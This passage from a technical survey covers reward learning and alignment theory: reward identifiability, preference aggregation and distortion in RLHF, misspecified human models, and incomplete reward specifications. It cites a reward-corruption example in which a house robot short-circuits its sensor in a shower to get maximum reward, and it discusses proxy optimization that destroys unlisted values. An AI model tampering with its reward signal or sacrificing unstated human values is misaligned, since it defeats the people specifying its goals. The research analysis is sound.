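Suppose a client always buys the express ticket. The client may value speed and choose well, dislike speed and always choose badly, or care about nothing and buy express tickets out of habit. Watching the client in more situations doesn't help, because each explanation can be paired with a planner (a rule for turning rewards into behaviour) that accounts for what the client does in all of them.

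Preferring simple explanations does not rule out strange ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back adds almost nothing to the program, so the explanation that a client loves speed is about as simple as the explanation that the client hates it. A planner that repeats the observed behaviour is also close to the simplest possible explanation.

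They also argue that a realistic account of human biases is more complex than these strange ones. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a realistic planner would have to specify the size of every such effect. This part of the argument is informal, and the whole argument depends on a reasonable programming language. But the reversed-sign problem remains even if realistic planners turn out to be simple. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as approximately rational. They argue that people must share some of these assumptions, because people often agree about what others want.

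To see what this means for regret, suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and that for every consistent reward r, the mirror image 1 − r is also consistent. A policy worth v under r is worth 1 − v under the mirror image. Let the best and worst policies under r be worth M and m. The regrets of the policy under the two rewards are then

M − v and (1 − m) − (1 − v) = v − m.

The two regrets add up to M − m, which is the regret of the worst policy under r, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. Every policy's worst-case regret is therefore at least half the largest regret any policy could have. Action c had a smaller regret than this limit only because the learner knew it was worth 0.8 under either reward, whereas in a mirror image it is worth 0.2.

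The theorem comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies agents that see a possibly false reward signal. In its example, a house robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and gives it the maximum reading. If any corruption is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reading is the one from the shower or the one from baking cakes. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves a similar result for proportional regret. If one of two states has all the reward and the agent doesn't know which, it can't do better than alternate between them and lose half the reward.

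Everitt and colleagues also describe how to avoid this problem by letting the agent learn about a state's reward while it is in other states. If at most two states produce false reports, five reports from different states are enough to determine the shower's reward, because at least three are true. With such feedback for every state, the agent's average regret per step goes to zero. The agent must know a limit on the number of unreliable states, which is the kind of assumption that the impossibility result excludes.

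### Worst case or average

The worst case can be a poor guide if it is very unlikely. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) argue in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that the worst-case choice of policy can be too conservative and is generally hard to compute. The choice also depends on an arbitrary limit on the size of rewards. If a reward fits an expert's optimal behaviour, so does the same reward multiplied by 1,000, which multiplies every regret by 1,000. Without a limit, the worst-case regret can be infinite for every policy.

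A Bayesian learner instead gives each reward a prior probability and minimizes the average regret. This is much easier to compute because the best value under each reward doesn't depend on the learner's choice and a policy's value is linear in the reward. The learner therefore only needs to find the best policy for the average of the consistent rewards. With even odds in the three-action example, the actions' average rewards are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, so the Bayesian learner chooses c, as the worst-case learner does. If the first reward has a probability of 95%, the Bayesian learner chooses a, which lowers the expected regret from 0.2 to 0.05 but risks a regret of 1.

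Data usually correct a bad prior, but they can't change the relative odds of rewards that are all consistent with the feedback. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each reward by how well that reward predicted the data. All consistent rewards predict the data equally well, so their relative odds remain the same as in the prior.

Even a uniform prior over rewards can favour some policies over others. Suppose a client gives speed a weight w and price a weight 1 − w, and the learner considers every w between 0 and 1 equally likely. The express train is then worth w, the overnight coach 1 − w and the regional train 0.7. The regional train is best for 40% of the weights and each of the others for 30%, so the learner favours the regional train before seeing any evidence. Lazzati and Metelli prove that uniform priors over rewards can have this bias, and construct priors that treat all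 policies equally.

For an optimal expert who always takes the same action in a given state, the prior leads to an average reward equivalent to 1 for the expert's action in each state the expert visited and 0 for any other action there. In the paper's simulations, the resulting policy mainly repeats the expert's actions, even in a grid where each arrow action now moves the agent in the opposite direction. This makes sense if the expert valued the actions themselves, but not if the expert was trying to reach a place. The priors are also guaranteed to treat policies equally only in the environment where the expert acted.

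Everitt and colleagues show how badly a Bayesian agent can do if its prior is wrong. Suppose that, of 100 states, at most two give false rewards and at least ten have an observed reward of 0.9 or more. After visiting every state, the agent stays in the one with the highest expected true reward. But the same observations are possible if that state's true reward is 0.01 and the state that looked worst has a true reward of 1. In that case, the agent has a regret of 0.99 per step forever. Its prior may make this case very unlikely, but no observation supports that judgement.

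Randomizing partly helps. If the agent instead chooses at random among the ten states with the highest observed rewards, at least eight of them have true rewards of 0.9 or more. Its average regret is at most 0.28 whichever two states are false, and at most 0.1 if none are.

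## When people's judgements do not follow the assumed model

A chatbot that advises students on college applications can mention a grant for low-income students or leave it out. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use this case to show how honest feedback can lead a learner to the wrong reward. Suppose that 60% of students can't get the grant and prefer the answer without it (answer A) by 1 unit of reward. The other 40% need the grant and prefer the answer that mentions it (answer B) by 10 units. Averaged over all students, B is better by

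0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 1 = 3.4.

The developer asks many students which answer they prefer, and each picks the one that is better for them. A wins 60% of the comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model predicts this share if A's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4) = ln 1.5, or about 0.41. The chatbot therefore gives answer A, which leaves out the grant, and has a regret of 3.4.

More data makes this mistake more likely. With 25 comparisons, B wins a majority by luck 15% of the time. With 101 comparisons this happens 2% of the time, and with 10,000 it almost never happens.

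An agnostic guarantee doesn't help, because it compares the learned rule with the one that best predicts the labels. *Mind the Gap* (2026) gives such a guarantee, with extra terms for the approximation error, for reward models when people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

In the grant example these terms are zero, since a lead of 0.41 predicts the 60% share exactly. Testing the reward model on new comparisons would therefore reveal nothing wrong. The error comes from the assumption that connects rewards to choices, not from the reward class, which also contains a function that puts B ahead by 3.4.

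### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's judgements but isn't an input to the reward model. In the example, the hidden context is the student's income. It could also be the instructions a rater received or a bias in the rater's judgement.

Hidden context would do less harm if students had given numerical scores. A least-squares fit to the scores converges to the average reward of each answer, so it would favour B. Comparisons leave out how strong a preference is, as in Whitfill and Slocum's example of the medical error. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons aren't enough to identify which response has the higher average reward.

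With more than two responses, the Bradley–Terry fit follows the voting rule from Zhao and colleagues' example, the Borda count. If all pairs are equally common in the data, it ranks responses by the average share of comparisons they win. A response can win every one of its match-ups and still not come first. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 2, 1 and 0:

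| Response | True reward | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 1 | 40% | – | 88% | 64% |
| C | 0 | 40% | 12% | – | 26% |

In every pair, most raters choose the better option, but the fitted reward is highest for B because raters easily notice that B is better than C and often miss that A is better than both.

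The fit ranks responses by average reward if hidden context affects all of them in the same way, as independent noise with the same distribution would. Income does not meet this condition, because it matters far more for an answer about the grant than for one about essay deadlines.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also found hidden context in a public dataset of chatbot comparisons. Raters judged one part by helpfulness and the other by harmlessness, but a reward model trained on both isn't given the standard used for each comparison. They tested reward models on jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher 4% of the time, and one trained on all the data did so 25% of the time.

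Their remedy is to estimate a distribution of scores for each response and judge the response by a score near the bottom of that distribution. This applies pessimism to disagreement between judgements, whereas earlier methods applied it to a lack of data. It reduced the 25% to 13%, while accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell only from 68% to 66%. Whether this caution is desirable depends on the case. In the grant example, it could favour either answer, depending on how the model sets the level of each score.

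### How much average reward comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average reward to the average reward of the learned policy. A distortion of 2 means that the learned policy may get only half the best achievable average reward. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that each person follows their own Bradley–Terry model, choosing x over y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))). A larger β means that people choose more consistently.

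If each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

β / (4σ(β) − 2),

however many people take part. This is 1.08 for β = 1, 2.5 for β = 5 and 5.0 for β = 10.

The limit exists because the logistic curve is steepest at zero, so weak preferences shift more votes per unit of reward than strong ones. Take β = 5 and suppose that about 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and every other response at 0.1. The minority chooses the special response over any other 99% of the time and the majority does so 38% of the time, so it gets 50% of the votes overall. Votes are therefore evenly split for every pair of responses, and the learner can't tell which response is special, even though its average reward is 0.20 and that of each other response is 0.08.

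People's errors can help here, as they did with the delivery customer. If the students in the grant example followed the Bradley–Terry model, 27% of the majority would choose B by mistake, while almost nobody in the minority would choose A. A would then win only 44% of comparisons, and the learner would correctly choose B. But errors aren't always enough. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) consider a similar population, split 70 to 30, in which A wins at least 51% of comparisons no matter how strongly the minority prefers B.

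RLHF can do much worse than the general limit. Suppose that β is 10 and people value three responses as follows:

| Share of people | Response a | Response b | Response c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Response c beats both a and b almost every time, but b beats c slightly more often than a does (0.10% against 0.06%). If c is some 2,000 times as common in the data as a or b, these rare wins determine the fitted rewards, and b's is higher than a's. If the reference policy also almost never gives c, and a limit on KL divergence keeps the new policy from giving it much more often, RLHF chooses b, which has an average reward of 0.001, although a would earn 0.1. Gölz and colleagues prove that this kind of loss can grow exponentially with β.

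They also show that an alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, achieves the best possible distortion. It seeks a policy whose responses win at least half of all comparisons, on average, against those of any other allowed policy. In this example it would compare a with b directly and choose a, which wins 73% of the time. But with only two responses it follows the majority, so in the original grant example, where students make no errors, it would still leave out the grant.

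A developer who knows something about each user can avoid choosing one response for everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train a single policy that achieves the best possible distortion bound for every group on a given list, even if the groups overlap. The data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but in inverse proportion to the smallest group's share of users. If nearly all members of a group have the same favourite response, and the policy is free to give it, the group's distortion approaches 1. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, the distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The gain depends on knowing the right groups, and the general limit still applies if group membership is unrelated to preferences.

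### How small errors in the human model affect the reward

The grant example involves a large modelling error. If B is better by 3.4, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 3% of students will choose A, but 60% do. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a nearly correct model of people is good enough.

Their first result is that a nearly correct model of the demonstrator can still lead to a badly wrong reward. They consider a learner that infers a reward from demonstrations with continuous actions, such as steering angles. For any dataset and any assumed model of the demonstrator, they construct a true demonstrator who is as close to that model as desired, measured by KL divergence in every situation. Yet the squared error in the inferred reward parameters is more than half the largest possible.

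The construction changes the demonstrator's behaviour only at the exact actions in the dataset. For example, a narrow spike in the probability density at a steering angle of 12.3 degrees contains almost no probability, so it hardly affects the KL divergence. But maximum likelihood depends only on the density at the observed actions, so if 12.3 degrees is in the data, the spike can completely change which reward fits best. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the demonstrator's quirks would have to match the dataset exactly.

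Their second result excludes such spikes. It requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters θ, which means that it curves downward by at least some amount c everywhere. Roughly, once raising a parameter has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. The expected squared error is then at most

(2/c) · KL(true behaviour ‖ assumed behaviour),

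where the divergence is an average over the situations the demonstrator visits. The bound is linear in the divergence, but it applies to the squared error, so halving the error in θ may require a four times smaller divergence.

The constant c can also be very small. For a single Bradley–Terry comparison with the reward difference as the only parameter, c is about 0.2 if that difference is at most 1, but 0.007 if it can be as large as 5, which makes the bound about 30 times weaker. Hong and colleagues nevertheless found that small errors in the human model didn't cause large reward errors in simple grid tasks and a lunar landing game. They tested simulated biases and a bias estimated from real players.

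The kind of error matters as well as its size. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of behaviour will ever be free of errors, and derive exact conditions that determine which errors each standard model tolerates. One standard model is Boltzmann rationality, in which an action's probability grows exponentially with its value. In a one-step problem, a learner using this model gives the highest reward to the action people choose most often. It therefore finds the best action as long as people choose that action more often than any other, even if the exact frequencies are far from the model's predictions. The grant example does not meet this condition, because people do not choose the best action most often.

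A wrong assumption about how people value the future is more harmful. Suppose a client can have something worth 1 today or something worth 1.5 tomorrow, and halves the value of anything that comes a day later. The client takes the first option, because the second is worth only 0.75 to them today. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.9 concludes that the second option is worth at most 1.11 when it arrives. If it later has to choose between that option and one worth 1.2, both available immediately, it will wrongly choose the one worth 1.2.

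Misjudging how randomly someone acts is usually harmless. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that for a common model of noisy experts, this mistake only multiplies the inferred reward by a constant. If the expert is twice as sensitive to rewards as the learner assumes, all inferred rewards double and their order stays the same. The scale does matter in RLHF, where doubling the reward has the same effect as halving the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

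*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) adds a case to those of Armstrong and Mindermann, in which a learner that only watches can't distinguish a biased person from an unbiased one in an environment with rescaled rewards.

### Two worlds with the same labels

Gaikwad (2025), in the working paper *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, tries to calculate how many comparisons a learner needs when feedback is biased on some prompts. Gaikwad assumes that a share α of prompts is hard and that there are two possible worlds, whose rewards differ only on those prompts. On a hard prompt, raters choose the truly better response with probability 1/2 + ε in the first world and 1/2 − ε in the second. On all other prompts, they choose either response with equal probability. Here γ is the average regret in the first world from using the policy that is best for the second.

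Gaikwad's first theorem states that after n comparisons, any learner has an expected regret in one of the worlds of at least

(γ/4) · exp(−nακ), where κ = 4ε · atanh(2ε).

The second theorem adds an oracle that identifies which prompts are hard. With it, the learner supposedly reduces its regret to η using (1/(2αε²)) · ln(γ/η) comparisons.

Suppose α and ε are both 0.1 and the better response on a hard prompt is worth 1 more than the other, so γ is 0.1. The first formula falls below 0.00001 after 1,000 comparisons. According to the second, about 2,300 comparisons reduce regret to 0.001. Biased feedback therefore seems able to delay learning but not prevent it.

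The construction doesn't support this conclusion. In the paper's simulated environment, the second world reverses the rewards on hard prompts. If response 1 is better in the first world, for example, raters choose it 60% of the time. In the second world response 2 is better, but raters still choose response 1 at the same rate, so the labels are identical in both worlds.

The proof compares the 60% chance with the 40% chance as if the learner could observe the difference. But these are the chances that raters choose the better response, and the learner doesn't know which response is better. The labels would differ if only one thing changed between the worlds:

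| What changes on hard prompts | Response 1 wins in the first world | Response 1 wins in the second world | Consequence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Better response and direction of bias | 60% | 60% | The learner can't tell the worlds apart |
| Better response only | 60% | 40% | The learner can find the better response |
| Direction of bias only | 60% | 40% | The same response is best in both worlds |

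The exponential formula suits the second row, where raters favour the better response in both worlds and the only problem is noise in the labels. In Gaikwad's construction, whatever the learner does on a hard prompt, its regrets in the two worlds add up to the full difference between the responses. Its expected regret in one of the worlds is therefore at least γ/2, or 0.05 in the example, for every n. The first theorem remains true because its bound is always lower than this, but the regret never shrinks towards zero.

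The second theorem is false for this construction. A learner that collects labels only on the flagged prompts still sees response 1 win 60% of the time in both worlds, so it cannot tell whether raters lean towards the better response or away from it. Since the direction is the same for all hard prompts, one fully reliable judgement on a hard prompt would reveal it, provided the learner also knows which response raters usually favour there. If the direction varied from prompt to prompt, the learner would need a reliable judgement for each hard prompt.

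### What robust methods can guarantee

Some methods keep the preference model even though it is wrong, and try to make better use of the data. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning*, Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first train a more flexible model of people's choices, which need not give each response a single score. They then use its predictions on extra pairs from the reference policy to cancel some of the random variation in the reward model's training data. On the helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, the resulting responses won 77% to 81% of comparisons with responses from standard methods.

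Their theorem splits the expected regret into a part from sampling noise and a part that would remain with unlimited data. The method reduces the first part and leaves the second unchanged. In the grant example the second part is 3.4, so the method would reach the same wrong answer. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) finds a similar split for a learner with an inaccurate model of its environment. More comparisons reduce the sampling error but not the error from the inaccurate model.

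Aouad and colleagues change what the learner estimates. They show that the standard fit can give too little weight to people with strong preferences. When differences between responses follow a normal distribution, people whose choices vary less get less weight. The variance is 0.25 for someone who chooses each response half of the time and about 0.01 for someone who chooses one of them 99% of the time.

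Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator selects the reward function whose rankings agree with the most individual choices, regardless of the size of the reward differences. If people's preferences are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always favours the response with the higher average reward, and the estimator ranks responses correctly. In a simulation based on data from real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. The guaranteed error shrinks only as n^(−1/3), so halving it takes eight times as much data. Preferences in the grant example are not symmetric, and the sign estimator would also choose A.

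With several raters, the learner can average out their random errors but not the biases they share. Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, study a learner that gets a comparison from each of M sources in each of K episodes. For every source, the probabilities of its choices differ from the ideal ones by at most ω in total. Up to constants and logarithms, their algorithm has a total regret of

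√(K/M) + ω,

and no algorithm can do substantially better. For 10,000 episodes, 25 sources and ω = 50, this comes to 70. Treating all labels as unbiased can raise the regret to the order of ω√K, or 5,000.

The guarantee is most useful when bias is temporary or rare. If every source is off by 0.01 in every episode, ω grows from 100 after 10,000 episodes to 10,000 after a million. The average regret per episode stays at about 0.01, even with thousands of sources.

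A learner can also try to estimate how reliable each rater is. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) multiply the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry model by a reliability score that depends on known facts about the rater. A score near zero means that the rater guesses, and a negative score that they tend to choose the worse response. The algorithm alternates between improving the reward and the reliability scores. If it starts close enough to the truth, it converges and provides confidence intervals for the rewards, which a developer can use to select responses pessimistically.

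The learner has to know part of the reliability formula in advance. Otherwise it could reverse the signs of all rewards and all reliability scores without changing any prediction, as Armstrong and Mindermann found for rewards and planners. Liu and colleagues also assume that everyone shares the same true reward. In the grant example, their model could fit the data by treating low-income students as raters who reliably choose the worse answer.

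Xing's model allows reliability to vary between comparisons. The log-odds of choosing one response over another are

d + a · Δ,

where Δ is the true reward difference, a is how much attention the rater pays to it, and d is a tendency to choose one response regardless of quality, perhaps because it is longer. If a is the same for all comparisons and d is zero, the Bradley–Terry fit only changes the scale of the reward. If a varies, the fit can produce the wrong ranking, as in the example with three responses.

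Xing proves that choices alone can't separate the three quantities. An even split may mean that two responses are equally good, or that one contains a serious error that nobody notices. Even if d is zero and the learner knows a, low attention greatly increases the number of labels needed. To tell with 95% reliability whether Δ is 1 or −1, the learner needs at least 4 labels if a is 1, and at least 32,400 if a is 0.01. If a can be zero, no number of labels is enough. A uniform guarantee therefore requires a minimum level of attention.

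There is some evidence that real choices don't fit a single reward. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between pairs of language models on Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site. The votes contained cycles, in which one model tends to beat a second, the second a third, and the third the first. There were more cycles than chance would explain if each model had a single score, but the best single set of scores predicted the votes only slightly worse than a statistical model without this restriction. Inattention is one possible cause, but cycles can also arise from combining the votes of different people on different prompts.

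Recording more than people's choices, such as their response times, can help. In an experiment that Xing reanalysed, 25 people made 31,854 judgements about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice contained almost no information about how much closer one bar was, but response times contained some. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. When raters compare chatbot answers, a fast choice might also come from someone who didn't read them, so a developer would first have to check what response times indicate in that setting.

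## When the specification is a list of requirements and some are missing

Developers can list their requirements instead of inferring a reward from people's judgements, but they will probably leave something out. The harm depends on whether the agent can earn more reward by sacrificing the missing requirement. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) includes a mild case, in which a language model can answer a question correctly with or without following the user's other instructions. If training rewards only correctness, the model may learn to ignore those instructions, but doing so earns it no extra reward. The harm can be much greater when the missing requirement competes with the listed ones for resources.

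### When attributes compete for resources

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model the world as a set of attributes that people value. More of any attribute is better but uses more of a shared resource, and each attribute has a minimum value. The agent's reward function includes only some of them, and the agent keeps changing the world to increase that reward.

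One of their examples is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention, so the squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, no value can fall below 0, and the designers reward only revenue and engagement. As the system shifts resources to these two, utility first rises from 16 to its maximum of 20, where all four values are 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are both 7.07 and the other two are 0, which reduces utility to 14.1, lower than at the start.

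Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the process converges, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it and use the freed resources for an attribute that the reward mentions.

The damage depends on how low the attribute can go. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. Utility is x + y, and the resource limit is 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The best state has x = y = 3.32 and a utility of 6.64. An agent rewarded only for x produces these results:

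| Lowest possible y | Final x | Final utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |
| −100 | 4.32 | −95.68 |

Between the first row and the last, the agent gives up 100 units of beauty for 0.07 units of happiness.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also work out when every incomplete reward has this effect. They consider the set of states that the resource limit allows and whose utility is at least u. If this set is closed and bounded for every u, then optimizing any incomplete reward eventually pushes utility down to any given level, provided that an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The converse also holds. Roughly, the condition on the set means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

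Diminishing returns usually produce this situation. In Neth's example, at x = 4 and y = 2, a small amount of resources raises utility four times as much if the agent spends it on y rather than x. With constant returns, the result depends on which attribute is missing. If utility is x + 2y and x + y ≤ 5, as in another case Neth considers, rewarding only y is harmless because each unit moved from x to y raises utility by 1, but rewarding only x would lower utility without limit if y could fall without limit, because each unit moved from y to x lowers utility by 1.

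Neth has two objections to the theorem as an explanation of why optimizing a partial reward goes wrong. First, the theorem doesn't show that any actual agent does harm, because the lowest possible values may not be low enough for utility to fall. If y can't fall below 0, an agent that starts at x = y = 2 and maximizes x raises utility from 4 to 4.25. Second, the condition excludes every utility function that has a worst possible value, including all the rewards between 0 and 1 in earlier sections. With such a reward, an omission can't reduce the true reward by more than 1, although it can still lead to one of the worst available outcomes.

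### Holding things fixed and updating the reward

One remedy is to forbid the agent to change any unmentioned attribute, so that every gain in reward is also a gain in utility. In Neth's example, an agent that starts at x = y = 2 and holds y fixed can raise x to 4, which gives a utility of 6. But the agent then has to protect attributes that nobody has listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is hard to do reliably.

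People could also watch the agent and update its reward at regular intervals. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the agent might destroy a large amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain before the first update. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the agent is efficient and reduces unmentioned attributes only to free resources for the ones in its reward. Under this assumption, people should list the attributes on which extra resources currently do the most good. The agent is certain to improve the outcome if it makes only small changes between updates, much as the seller's line was reliable only near the current price. The guarantee no longer holds once the best unlisted attribute is as good a use of resources as the listed ones, which may happen before the optimum is reached.

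Combining the two remedies does lead to the optimum. At each update, people list the attributes with the highest and the lowest return on resources, and the agent trades one against the other while holding everything else fixed. This helps someone who can't convey a long list all at once. But people have to know how much every attribute matters at that moment to choose the two, so the method doesn't help someone who has overlooked an attribute.

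### Complete lists and patched lists

Mentioning every attribute isn't enough if the reward weighs them wrongly. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that runs a restaurant and whose reward increases with both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. The agent may still spend the whole budget on cheap ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to unhappy customers. They prove that for every state in which no attribute can rise without another falling, there is a reward that increases in every attribute and leads the agent to that state. This includes the one of these states that people like least. They don't show that training is likely to produce such rewards. In Neth's example with a lowest y of 0, a reward that gives x at least 19 times the weight of y has the same result as one that omits y.

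Developers can correct a reward whenever they notice a failure, but Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that there are too many possible failures to rule out one by one. They derive a minimum for the information about people's true preferences that a safe reward function must contain:

(1/p) · KL(v ‖ v₀).

Here v is the lowest acceptable value, and v₀ is slightly above the value of optimizing a reward unrelated to what people want. The divergence compares two coins that come up heads with probabilities v and v₀. p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one outcome. If p is small, the reward function has to identify many safe outcomes, because most of them will be unattainable.

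For v = 0.5, v₀ = 0.01 and p = one in a million, the minimum is only about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, a single outcome could take terabytes to describe and a designer might have to specify millions or billions of them. The formula gives such large totals only if acceptable outcomes are extraordinarily rare or p is far smaller. It also assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another, or at most that outcomes fall into known groups with equal rewards. If what is learned about one outcome applies to others, designers may need to supply much less information.

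### Requirements as a population

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) ask, in *Alignment via Generalization*, whether a model that satisfies the requirements used in training will also satisfy ones it has not encountered. They call this learning problem Aligned-PAC learning.

A requirement consists of a loss function ℓ that scores how badly the model does on an example, a distribution D of examples, and a threshold τ for the highest acceptable average loss. Suppose that hazards make up one in 10,000 situations on the road. Driving model A's loss is 0.01 lower than model B's in routine traffic, but in hazards it is 0.6, compared with 0.1 for B. Because hazards are so rare, A still has the lower average loss overall. A would fail a separate requirement that tests only hazards, with a threshold of 0.15, however well it did in routine traffic. *Learning Samples Importance* (2026) gives the same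 reason for using separate thresholds instead of a weighted sum of losses.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua treat the requirements as random draws from a population T. The aim is to find a model h that minimizes the probability of violating a newly drawn requirement:

P[E[ℓ(h, x)] > τ],

where the probability is over requirements from T and the expectation is over examples x from D. This is a milder demand than those in earlier sections. An omnipredictor has to serve every loss in its family, and minimax regret guards against the worst consistent reward, while here the model may fail a small share of requirements.

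Thresholds also change the agent's incentives. In Neth's example, an agent rewarded for maximizing x benefits from every unit of y it destroys. An agent that starts at x = y = 3 and only has to reach x = 3.5 can do so without reducing y, for a utility of 6.5. But a state with x = 3.5 and y = 0 also satisfies the requirement, so y is protected only if another requirement covers it.

### Measuring the misalignment gap

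Suppose a developer has trained a model on a known list of requirements and wants to know how it would do on the rest of the population of requirements. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua score each requirement by the square of the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the requirement's threshold, or 0 if it doesn't. Losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1. The misalignment gap is the average score over the population minus the average score over the training requirements. A small gap is reassuring only if the training score is also small, since a model that violates every requirement by the same amount has a gap of 0.

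The simplest way to estimate the gap is to draw N fresh requirements, test the model on k examples of each, and average the scores. The developer does the same with N random draws from the training list, using new examples, and subtracts the second average from the first. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate is within ε of the true gap if

N = (8/ε²) ln(4/δ) and k = 1/ε,

both rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that means 3,506 fresh requirements with 10 examples each. Testing the training requirements doubles the number of examples, to 70,120 in all.

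The guarantee holds for any model, however complex, because the developer fixes the model before drawing the new requirements. A developer who changes the model in response to the results needs new requirements for the next test.

Because the scores are squares, an average score of 0.1 could mean that the model exceeds every threshold in the population by 0.32. Lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces that excess to 0.1, but takes about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples.

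### Why the simple estimate is too high

If each loss on a requirement is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the threshold is 0.5, the model exactly meets the requirement and its true score is 0. In a sample of k = 10 examples, the average loss will sometimes be above 0.5 and sometimes below. Averages above 0.5 count as violations, but those below count as 0, so they don't cancel, and the expected score is 1/(8k), or 0.0125. Adding more requirements of this kind doesn't reduce this bias and only makes the developer more certain of the wrong score. The bias shrinks only with more examples per requirement, so k has to grow as ε falls.

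Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's second method, a multilevel estimator, removes most of this bias more efficiently. It starts with a rough score from a single example per requirement and adds a series of corrections. The correction at level j uses 2^j examples of one requirement and equals the score of the whole sample minus the average score of its two halves.

Suppose the same requirement has two examples. If one loss is 1 and the other is 0, the two halves of the sample score 0.25 and 0, which average 0.125. The whole sample has an average loss of 0.5 and scores 0, so the correction is −0.125. If the two losses are equal, the correction is 0. The average correction is therefore −0.0625, which cuts the initial bias of 0.125 in half, and each further level halves the remaining bias.

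Each correction at level j needs a number of examples that grows as 2^j, but corrections at higher levels are smaller and their variance falls at least as fast as 1/4^j, so the developer needs fewer of them. The total number of examples therefore grows only as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for the simple method. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that no method can achieve slower growth than 1/ε² in either examples or fresh requirements.

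The constants are much less favourable. With the sample sizes in the proof, the multilevel method needs about 4.05 million examples for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, about 58 times as many as the simple method. It also needs more than a million fresh requirements. It saves examples only when ε is below about 0.0015, where even the simple method needs over 15 million fresh requirements. The advantage is therefore theoretical for now, though a tighter analysis might lower these numbers.

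### A cheaper pass-or-fail test

A developer who wants assurance that violations are rare, and doesn't need to measure the gap, can use far fewer requirements. The developer draws some at random, tests the model on a few examples of each, and accepts it only if its average loss is within the threshold every time. The certificate concerns violations by more than a margin γ. The numbers needed are

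(2/ε) ln(1/δ) requirements and (ln 2)/(2γ²) examples of each.

For ε = γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to 60 requirements with 35 examples each, or 2,100 in total. If the model exceeds more than 10% of thresholds by over 0.1, each test has more than a 10% chance of drawing such a requirement, and 35 examples then reveal the violation at least half of the time. The model's chance of passing all 60 tests is therefore below 0.95^60, or about 4.6%.

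However, a model that exactly meets its thresholds can easily fail the test by bad luck. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a 95% chance of passing all 60 tests only if the model's losses are at least about 0.32 below their thresholds. With ten times as many examples per requirement, a margin of 0.1 is enough.

### Combining models to meet every training requirement

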